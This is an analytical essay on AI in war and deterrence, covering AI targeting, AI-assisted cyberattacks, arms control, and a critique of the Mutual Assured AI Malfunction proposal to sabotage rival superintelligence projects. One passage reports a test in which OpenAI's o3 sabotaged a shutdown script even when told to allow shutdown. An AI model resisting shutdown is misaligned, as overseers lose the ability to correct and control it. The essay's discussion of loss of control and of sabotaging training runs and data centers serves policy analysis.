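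Faster targeting did not win the war. Nearly nine months later, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers using the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". AI also doesn't necessarily make strikes more careful. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early AI targeting in Somalia reduced civilian harm. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* warns that analysts still need to know when to question the AI.

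The gain from being the only side to use AI may therefore be smaller than commanders think. But reducing it from 5 to 2 would not change the best choice in a single round, and governments act on the gain they expect. Fast targeting probably helps the attacker most in the first days of a war, when the attacker chooses the timing and has a long list of fixed targets. It should help less once the defender has moved or hidden the targets that remain.

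### What AI adds to cyber operations

Dodge and Hochberg describe two examples that Anthropic disclosed. In November 2025, the company said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to carry out 80–90% of an espionage campaign without human help. The group targeted about 30 organizations and broke into roughly four. In April 2026, Anthropic said its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, including a 27-year-old flaw. Independent reviewers had checked about 198 of them by hand.

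Dodge and Hochberg conclude that a single company can now produce more offensive cyber capability than a state can. That goes too far, because finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, and Anthropic first gave its model to defenders who could repair the flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that tools that find software flaws can help both attackers and defenders.

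*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives several reasons to expect AI to favor attackers. Attackers need to find only one weakness, AI lets them act in minutes, and many organizations struggle with even basic security. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that better defensive tools help only if organizations invest in them. Suppose AI reveals the same flaw to both sides on the same day, and the attacker needs one day to exploit it. A bank that installs the repair within a day is safe, but a hospital that takes 60 days is exposed for 59 days.

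The answer also depends on how one measures the offense-defense balance. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that the term can refer to the incentive to attack, the difficulty of attacking, or the damage an attack does. AI might make small intrusions much more common while helping well-funded defenders prevent the worst ones. A state with many hospitals and utilities that are slow to adapt would still have reason to fear a rival's AI and to want its own.

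### Why uncertainty encourages adoption

Even a government with no wish to exploit its rival may decide to use AI. Suppose it places no value on being the only side using AI, so that it loses 1 by using AI whatever the rival does. It loses 5 if it refrains while the rival uses AI. It should then adopt AI if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the rival is secretly using it. Because software is so hard to monitor, the government may easily be that suspicious.

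Uncertainty about how well AI works has a similar effect. If AI had only a 10% chance of being decisive, and a state facing it without AI of its own would then lose 15, refraining would carry an expected loss of 1.5. Adopting AI at a loss of 1 would look like worthwhile insurance.

*AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), warns that such insurance may be riskier than it seems. Fear that others will deploy first could lead armed forces to skip tests, in what the paper calls a "race to the bottom" on safety. As an example of adopting technology too early, it cites Germany, which during the Second World War diverted money from proven weapons to jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters that matured only after the war. CNAS adds that governments may find it harder to judge each other's forces as military strength depends more on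 software, though AI could also improve their intelligence about rivals.

Jervis thought that peaceful states could reassure each other if defensive weapons looked different from offensive ones. With AI, they rarely do. Software that steers a drone into a supply truck is much like software that steers an interceptor into an attacking drone. The Ukrainian drone maker who spoke to NPR had previously sold AI pet cameras. To prove that its AI was only for defense, a state would have to reveal how that AI works, which carries the same risk as letting inspectors in.

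### Heavier punishments

Since responding in kind is too weak, a government might threaten something worse. The costs in this table are illustrative, and the last column gives the probability of punishment above which a threat would deter a gain of 5:

| Punishment | Cost to the violator | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | 10 | 50% |
| Conventional strikes | 25 | 20% |
| Nuclear retaliation | 100 | 5% |

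Sanctions are the most credible form of retaliation, because governments impose them often. But years of heavy sanctions have not kept Russia from building AI drones. Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding an American-designed Nvidia processor in one of them, the V2U. Sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, especially when the target's economy is as large as China's. A government whose own armed forces use AI would also struggle to persuade allies to punish another country for doing the same.

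Threats of conventional strikes are less credible in peacetime. Bombing a country because its officers use AI to sort intelligence would start a war over something much less harmful than the war itself. In wartime the two sides are already bombing each other, so the threat works only if the side making it has held back attacks it could still carry out.

A nuclear threat over ordinary AI use would be even less believable. Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" needs only a small risk of nuclear war, but with these payoffs no risk is both low enough for the victim to accept and high enough to deter the violator. The victim loses 5 when its rival alone uses AI, so it would not accept more than a 5% risk of a war in which it would lose 100. The violator gains 5, so only a risk above 5% would deter it. The victim can also cut its loss to 1 by using AI itself, and it would then have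 reason to accept at most a 1% risk to restore mutual restraint.

An AI-enabled attack on nuclear forces is different because the victim has much more at stake. Suppose nuclear war would be a loss of 100 for each side. The victim expects to lose 80 if it does nothing and is left at the attacker's mercy, while the attacker would gain 20. Any risk of nuclear war between 20% and 80% is then high enough to deter the attacker and low enough for the victim to accept. The United States and Russia already make threats of this kind.

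Lonergan also thinks, based on the mixed record of deterring cyberattacks, that particular uses of AI are easier to deter than military AI in general. She adds that automation could make a threat of punishment more credible but weaken reassurance, because a rival might doubt that anyone could stop the punishment even if the rival complied. Threats may also have to influence private AI companies, whose interests can differ from their government's.

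### The argument that restraint would be a mistake

In July 2026, Dodge and Hochberg argued that the United States should reject arms control for AI even if China offered it. They expect China to cheat while American courts and officials hold the United States to its promises. They also think China wants limits because it is behind in advanced models and chips, and slowing everyone else down would help it catch up. They argue that inspectors could not detect the cheating, because the same model can write a legal brief and draft a phishing campaign. Instead of arms control, they want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and deny its rivals chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and skilled people.

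They cite the Treaty of Versailles, which limited German armaments after the First World War, as support. Other governments knew that Germany was violating it but lacked the will to respond. This is a good example, and it concerns punishment more than detection. A government may be able to impose a severe penalty and still decide, each time, that the latest violation is not worth a confrontation.

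Their conclusion depends heavily on how likely China is to reciprocate. Suppose the United States values the next period 95% as much as the current one, and China would notice American use of AI at once. If the United States could detect Chinese cheating after one period, it should try conditional restraint if it thinks China is more than about 22% likely to reciprocate. If cheating stayed hidden for three periods, that threshold would rise to about 45%. Dodge and Hochberg put the chance that any treaty would limit cutting-edge work in autocratic states at "essentially zero". If they are right, the United States should not try conditional restraint.

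They support that estimate with China's record on trade agreements and the Soviet Union's on arms control, but the Soviet record is more mixed than they suggest. The Soviet Union secretly violated its promise not to make biological weapons. Yet under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, it and the United States destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each side's inspectors checked the other. Missiles are much easier to count than software, so the treaty's success is weak evidence that a broad limit on AI would work. But it does show that a rival without independent courts can keep an agreement when it expects to benefit and the other side can check.

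Denying China technology has enforcement problems too. Dodge and Hochberg describe an alleged scheme to divert restricted chips through Singapore, and report that at least eleven Chinese entities sought access to such chips through cloud services. Export controls can slow a rival even when some technology gets through, which is an advantage over a treaty that the rival secretly ignores. But Dodge and Hochberg cite independent estimates that control over the key technologies has a half-life of five to ten years, and they think the longer end of that range is achievable only with proper policies and enforcement.

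Their advice to move as fast as possible also fits badly with another part of their article. They report a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven of 100 when it was explicitly told to allow the shutdown. They take this as a sign that AI systems are developing "a mind of their own". If so, the United States has reason to test its military AI carefully whatever China does.

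Governments can also cooperate without giving up AI. The CNAS paper recommends confidence-building measures such as sharing information and notifying each other about AI-enabled systems. It compares them to a 1972 US-Soviet agreement to prevent dangerous incidents between the two navies at sea. China could still withhold information or lie, but the United States would lose much less because it would not have given up any weapons.

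## Threatening sabotage to stop the building of superintelligence

Threats to punish a rival for using military AI seldom outweigh the AI's value to that rival. A government might instead try to stop the rival from building the most powerful systems. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes this under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that tries to get sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, when the paper was published.

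MAIM covers the development of AI, not its use in war, so a country could comply fully and still let its drones choose their own targets. But it is the most developed proposal for AI deterrence, and it avoids some of the problems that weaken ordinary threats of retaliation.

### Why a state would not wait

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, explains why governments would fear a rival building superintelligence. A state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might find a way around its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Assurances would not help much, since Russia would hardly trust an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. The state building superintelligence might also lose control of it, which would endanger its allies as well as its enemies.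 Other states therefore have reason to object whether they expect the project to succeed or fail.

Both fears center on what Hendrycks and his coauthors call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research and development without people. Today they only assist human researchers. Sam Altman has speculated about AI doing a decade of research in a year. At that speed, a country that started six months ahead of its rival would soon lead by five years of research at today's pace.

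Critics doubt that such a lead would bring dominance. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney pointed out in April 2025 that China was only about six months behind the United States and could very likely steal American models. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think one country might have to be many steps ahead to dominate another, and that recursive self-improvement fast enough to create such a lead would also make it easier to lose control.

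Governments may act on the fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage from AI, even without knowing whether such an advantage is possible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) expects national security officials to worry more about this as the technology advances, even if the uncertainty remains.

### From espionage to missile strikes

Hendrycks and his coauthors describe an escalation ladder, which runs from quiet measures to open war:

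| Step | Example | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Recruiting someone inside an AI company | Reveals the project but does not slow it |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting a training run or damaging chips | Developers may notice and start again |
| Overt cyberattack | Shutting down a data center or its power supply | The victim can repair the damage and may retaliate |
| Strikes on data centers | Firing missiles at the buildings | An obvious act of war |
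| Broader hostilities | Attacking targets unrelated to AI | May become a general war |

The ladder gives the builder a chance to back down at each step. It also lets the saboteur find out whether a mild measure is enough before trying a harsher one.

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are currently easy to disrupt. The most advanced models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A company could fix some of these weaknesses, but that would take time and money away from research.

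To keep the threats from causing a war by accident, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to tell each other which projects they would attack and how. They propose building data centers far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people, and discouraging states from fortifying them in ways that look like a bid for dominance. Rivals would also check where chips are and inspect data centers, possibly with the help of AI, to avoid attacking those that only run consumer services such as shopping assistants.

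### How MAIM differs from MAD

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) deters mainly by denial, since the builder expects to lose the project before getting anything out of it. Despite the similar name, mutual assured destruction works differently, by threatening punishment after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. The threat can work even if the builder would never learn who carried out the sabotage, so attribution matters much less than it does for retaliation.

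*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formal reason for acting early. In its model of a nuclear standoff, a first strike succeeds with probability π, brings a gain V if it does, and leads to damage D if it doesn't. The attack itself costs I. Striking is worthwhile only if V is greater than

(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

If D is 1,000 and I is 10, an attacker with a 90% chance of success needs a gain of more than about 122 to justify attacking. With a 10% chance, it needs more than 9,100. Secure retaliatory forces deter an attack by keeping π, the attacker's chance of success, small. In the paper's model of a race to AGI, the winner dominates everyone else completely, so nobody can retaliate afterwards. Without the threat of retaliation that deterred the nuclear attacker, any deterrence has to take effect before the race ends.

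That conclusion depends on the winner being able to disarm its rivals. If submarines and mobile missiles would survive, as Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect, the losers could still retaliate, so they would have less to fear from losing. The case for MAIM is therefore strongest for those who are pessimistic about nuclear deterrence.

Hendrycks and Khoja don't expect MAIM to last as long as MAD has. They hope it will hold off destabilizing projects for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify better.

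### A red line that moves by degrees

MAIM's worst problem, judged by MIRI's seven conditions for a working threat, is its red line. Dan Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated research. But AI's contribution to research grows gradually, so a company can approach that point through many small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack.

Moving the line back to the capabilities that make automated research possible would not solve this. A company that trains a model to be better at programming will probably also make it better at AI research, whether it means to or not. Developers often cannot predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and they can improve a finished model considerably by giving it better tools. A foreign government has to judge all this with less information than the developer has.

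Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. Laws with vague words such as "reasonable" also restrain people. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold like "AGI" would be too vague, but they expect governments to clarify their limits by talking and, if necessary, by minor sabotage that shows a rival it has gone too far.

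These examples are less reassuring than they look. Everybody notices a cyberattack that blacks out a country, even if nobody said beforehand how large a blackout would count, but automating research produces no such sudden event. Courts settle what "reasonable" means case by case, and both parties usually accept the ruling, but the United States and China have no court for this. A government might also not recognize that minor sabotage was meant as a message.

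### Threshold or slope

Two companies published evidence on this question in September 2026. OpenAI wrote in "Research acceleration" that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had still needed human intervention. Anthropic, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, estimated that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It used its own models to make these ratings.

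Anthropic's figures show a continuous but very steep increase. The odds that Claude led a piece of work rose from about 1 to 99 to about 1 to 3 in six months. If they rose by the same factor again, Claude would lead over 90% of the work by February 2027. A forecast from two data points deserves little trust, but it suggests how quickly a modest share could become a dominant one. OpenAI's announcement sounds more like a threshold, but OpenAI chose the definition and decided when it had met it, and no outside observer could have seen the change happen.

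The effect on the speed of research may have more of a threshold in it. Suppose that automated work takes no time at all and that people need as long as before for the rest:

| Share of the work automated | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.4 times as fast |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Real research would speed up less, because experiments also have to wait for chips. (Anthropic's 26% doesn't measure full automation, since people supervise that work.) But the table shows why Hendrycks might be right to treat full automation as special, since most of the acceleration comes at the very end, when the work no longer has to wait for people.

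A spy would have trouble telling 90% from 99%, because the buildings and chips would be the same and the main difference would be how often employees step in. MIRI objects that a line at this point also leaves almost no time to react. A company could technically stay below the line by keeping a few people in the process, much as the officers who approved targets in 20 seconds kept a person involved.

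### Seeing a rival's progress in time

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) gives four reasons why governments might miss a recursion or imagine one. Chips and data centers are easy to watch but reveal little about better algorithms. A breakthrough might come faster than intelligence agencies can report it. Research is spread across many companies and places. And espionage could itself cause a crisis, because a spy who checks a rival's progress can also steal its methods.

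His main example is DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. DeepSeek had used much less money and hardware than American companies used for comparable models. R1 caught up with the leading models but did not overtake them, so it is only partial evidence that a country could reach superintelligence unnoticed. But it does show that counting a company's chips can give a poor estimate of what the company can do with them.

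False alarms may be more dangerous than missed projects. Suppose one in 20 large AI projects is attempting a recursion, and an intelligence agency recognizes 80% of those but wrongly suspects 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 projects, it would correctly identify 40 and wrongly accuse 95. About 70% of the projects it wanted to sabotage would not be attempting a recursion.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes war more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM, since governments would be just as frightened and badly informed if nobody had proposed MAIM. They also cite projections that recursive AI self-improvement would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond, and they expect MAIM to give states a reason to let each other inspect. This is a fair answer about the fear, but a policy of sabotaging suspicious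 projects makes each mistake more dangerous, because officials who would otherwise keep watching now have a plan to carry out.

MIRI also finds the argument about inspections circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade a rival to open its data centers, but the threat is convincing only if the threatening government can already see when to carry it out. A government could avoid this problem by threatening something else, such as the rival's power stations, until the rival lets inspectors in. MIRI knows of no precedent for this and thinks states would resist such blackmail.

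Secrecy would probably increase too. OpenAI and Anthropic published their figures voluntarily. If publishing a high figure might provoke sabotage, their governments would have good reason to stop them from publishing more.

### Sabotage that only delays

Even a government with full knowledge of a rival's project might fail to stop it. Wildeford and Delaney note that a country can rebuild a destroyed data center, move the training elsewhere, or spread it over many sites. MIRI adds that developers watch a training run closely and save copies as they go, so after discovering sabotage they can return to the last undamaged copy. Stuxnet, the most famous case of sabotage by software, damaged Iranian centrifuges, but according to MIRI it probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects covertly,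 which slowed both sides but did not stop them. MIRI's analyst had not seen even missile strikes halt AI development in an exercise, though he calls his sample limited.

Deterrence by denial works only if the project is likely to fail, so it matters whether sabotage would stop the project or only delay it. Suppose a project costs 100 and superintelligence would be worth 1,000 to the country that builds it. If the project has a 60% chance of surviving sabotage, its expected value is 600, and the country should go ahead. The project is a bad investment only if that chance is below 10%. If sabotage just adds a year, the country may pay for the extra year and still gain far more than it spends.

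A delay can still be useful if it changes which rival is ahead. If the leader is six months ahead and sabotage delays it by nine, it falls three months behind and loses its chance of sole control. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM makes a similar point about theft. Stealing a rival's model destroys nothing, but it closes the gap, so it could count as sabotage. A delay helps the saboteur in this way only if it is close behind, so China could hope to catch up in nine months but Russia could not.

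Hendrycks and Khoja give a different reply, arguing that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined state. The builder has to spend money on protection and may choose safer methods than a recursion to avoid the worst attacks. If it continues through several rounds of sabotage and refuses all inspections, its rivals also learn that it will not stop, though that knowledge is less useful if they have already tried everything short of missiles. These benefits are real, but smaller than the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction suggests.

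Sabotage does not erase knowledge. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that algorithms and chips will keep improving wherever people work on them, until a project no longer needs an enormous data center. They therefore expect deterrence to slow AI only temporarily.

### When the stakes seem unlimited

MIRI thinks leaders may accept almost any risk to get superintelligence because it is so important. If they believe the winner will rule the world and the loser may not survive, a threat to delay their project will hardly deter them. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND make a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives in to the threat loses its AI program, which is roughly the worst that could happen if it defied the threat, so it may as well keep going.

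Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe that a state expecting steadily worse sabotage would continue its AI program whatever the consequences. The later steps of the ladder would destroy more than the AI program, which answers Rehman's point. But relying on those steps changes the proposal from denial to punishment, which carries a greater risk of escalation.

The strongest argument for MAIM is that it might protect a country that holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the race with a payoff table in which each of two countries gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. They set the lone racer's payoff no higher than 3 because they doubt that building AGI first would bring decisive dominance. These payoffs are an improvement on the prisoner's dilemma, since a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back. But if the rival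 races, racing too brings 1 instead of 0, so even a slight suspicion that the rival will race makes racing the better choice. They answer that holding back makes the rival less likely to race.

Now suppose that a country that holds back can successfully sabotage one that races, so that the racer gets 1 and the other country gets 2. Holding back is then better whatever the rival does. It brings 3 instead of 1 if the rival also holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. If failed sabotage restores the original payoffs, sabotage has to succeed more than half the time for holding back to remain better in both cases. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against taking the numbers in their table seriously, and the same applies to these. But the example shows how MAIM could give countries a stronger reason to hold back than a mere promise of restraint would, and that this depends heavily on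 whether the sabotage works.

China's intentions also matter. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, do not think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet, and they worry that the United States could provoke it into starting. If they are right, reassuring China might achieve more than threatening it, and at less risk.

### How sabotage could lead to nuclear war

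A saboteur has to consider how the victim will respond. Wildeford and Delaney point out that under the American nuclear policy of 2018, a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might lead to a nuclear strike. A missile attack on an American data center would be even more provocative. China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. If American leaders expect China to make that choice, they will not take its threats of sabotage seriously.

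A strike makes sense only if it prevents a greater expected loss than it risks by provoking a war. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 30% chance that an American project will end in domination or disaster, which they count as a loss of 1,000, and a strike has a 50% chance of preventing it. The strike reduces their expected loss by 150. If nuclear war would also be a loss of 1,000, they should strike only if they think the risk of causing one is below 15%. For an attack with only a 10% chance of stopping the project, the limit falls to 3%. Weak sabotage is therefore a poor threat, because it does little harm and the saboteur has less reason to risk a war.

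Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the safer options, cyberattacks and covert sabotage, to stop working over time, because a well-funded project could use its own AI systems to fix software flaws and watch for spies. Only missiles would then be left. A government might fire at a data center wrongly believing that it held the most advanced system, perhaps after the rival had begun hiding its work. Both sides also have to know what would provoke an attack. A leader who doesn't realize that a rival regards a training run as a mortal threat will see the attack on it as unprovoked.

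The United States shows no sign of accepting that its data centers should stay vulnerable. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the country threaten sanctions and other penalties against states that steal its models or attack its AI infrastructure. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a similar idea alongside MAIM. Baum and colleagues suggested in 2022 that rival AI powers could live in relative peace if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. MAIM needs those attacks to remain possible, whereas the policy in *AI Security Priorities* tries to prevent them. If China adopted MAIM and the United States adopted that policy, China would threaten to attack American data centers to stop the building of superintelligence, and the United States would threaten to penalize China for such attacks.

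Hendrycks and Khoja reply that having no agreed steps would be worse, because a frightened state might go straight to a preventive war, especially one like Russia, which has a weak AI industry and little hope of catching up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that an unrestrained race could also turn nuclear, and say they cannot tell which course is riskier. Nobody else seems able to tell either, since estimating either risk means predicting how leaders would react to something that has never happened. Agreeing on the steps in advance is probably better than improvising them, but this only supports talks between governments and doesn't show that they should carry out the sabotage.

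### Earlier lines

MIRI suggests drawing the line much earlier, at something outsiders can see, such as large concentrations of computing power or the production of advanced chips.

| Proposed line | Could outsiders see a violation? | Could a state build superintelligence without crossing it? | Cost of respecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research | Hardly, without access to the company | Perhaps, by keeping a few people involved | Low |
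| Large concentrations of computing power | Usually, from their size, heat and electricity use | Possibly, with better algorithms or many small sites | High, since civilian AI uses the same data centers |
| Advanced chip production | Yes, because few factories can do it | Possibly, with chips it already has | Very high |

Limiting computing power is an old idea in this debate. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, called in *Time* for an international moratorium on the most advanced AI, and wrote that participating countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Attacking a large data center would do more damage at this stage than attacking a few research programs, because the builder would have to replace the chips.

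The limit would have to fall every year. If algorithms become three times as efficient annually, a project that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 3,700 in three years. A facility of that size is much easier to hide, and many more of them could exist for ordinary purposes. Companies could also divide the work among several sites, at some loss of efficiency. A limit on computing power would therefore be fairly clear at first but become less so. It might work for several years, about as long as Hendrycks and Khoja expect to need MAIM.

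Chip production is harder to hide. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and most of those chips come from factories in Taiwan. A new factory costs many billions of dollars and takes years to build, so sabotaging one would cause a much longer delay than the loss of a week of training. But chips already in use would keep working. The factories also make chips for phones, cars and hospital equipment, and Taiwan is where the United States and China are most likely to fight. American export controls already try to deny China the best chips and chipmaking machines without sabotage.

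The countries concerned have already crossed both earlier lines, just as they have crossed the line that a ban on military AI would draw. The United States and China both have huge data centers and are building more. A threat to sabotage them unless the building stops would be compellence, which is harder than deterrence. MIRI accepts that its approach would delay some other benefits of AI, but this understates the loss, because its stated aim is to forestall advanced AI altogether, including the medical and scientific uses that many people want most. The Trump administration says it is determined to win the race.

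### A multi-sovereign version

A 2026 variant tries to enforce the early line by treaty. An international organization would gather most of the world's advanced AI chips in a few remote, closely monitored sites and develop AI there. A minority of member states, perhaps 30%, could together switch off the chips remotely. Each state could also keep the means to attack the sites by itself, in case someone took control of the organization. The variant is called multi-sovereign because no single government or institution could protect a dangerous project from all the others.

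This would remedy several weaknesses of the original. Inspectors would be permanently stationed at the sites, so members would not have to rely on spies. Switching off chips is quicker and more reliable than corrupting a training run, and much less likely to start a war than a missile strike. In an organization of 20 states, any six could stop a project, so smaller countries would have real influence.

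Six states could also stop a harmless project in order to extract a favor. The country where a site stands might seize it and disable the switches, leaving the others with only missiles again. The largest difficulty is getting the organization started, because the United States and China would have to hand over their main advantage before they had seen it work. The variant's proposed solution is for a coalition of willing states, perhaps led by Europeans, to announce in advance what kinds of AI development would make them intervene, and to use this to press the others to join. France and Britain have nuclear weapons, but it's hard to imagine either threatening to attack American data centers over a treaty.

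Setting the line for sabotage earlier, at a limit on computing power, would solve some of MAIM's problems. Breaches of that limit would be much easier to detect than automated research, and sabotage at that stage would be more likely to cause a long delay. But an earlier line would not make governments more willing to attack each other's data centers, or make such attacks safer. It would also require both leading countries to give up much of what they want from AI and let each other check compliance. If they agreed, they would rely mainly on inspections, with the threat of sabotage as a last resort against cheating. Without an agreement, a state enforcing the limit alone would have to attack a nuclear-armed rival's industry years before anyone could show that the rival was building superintelligence.
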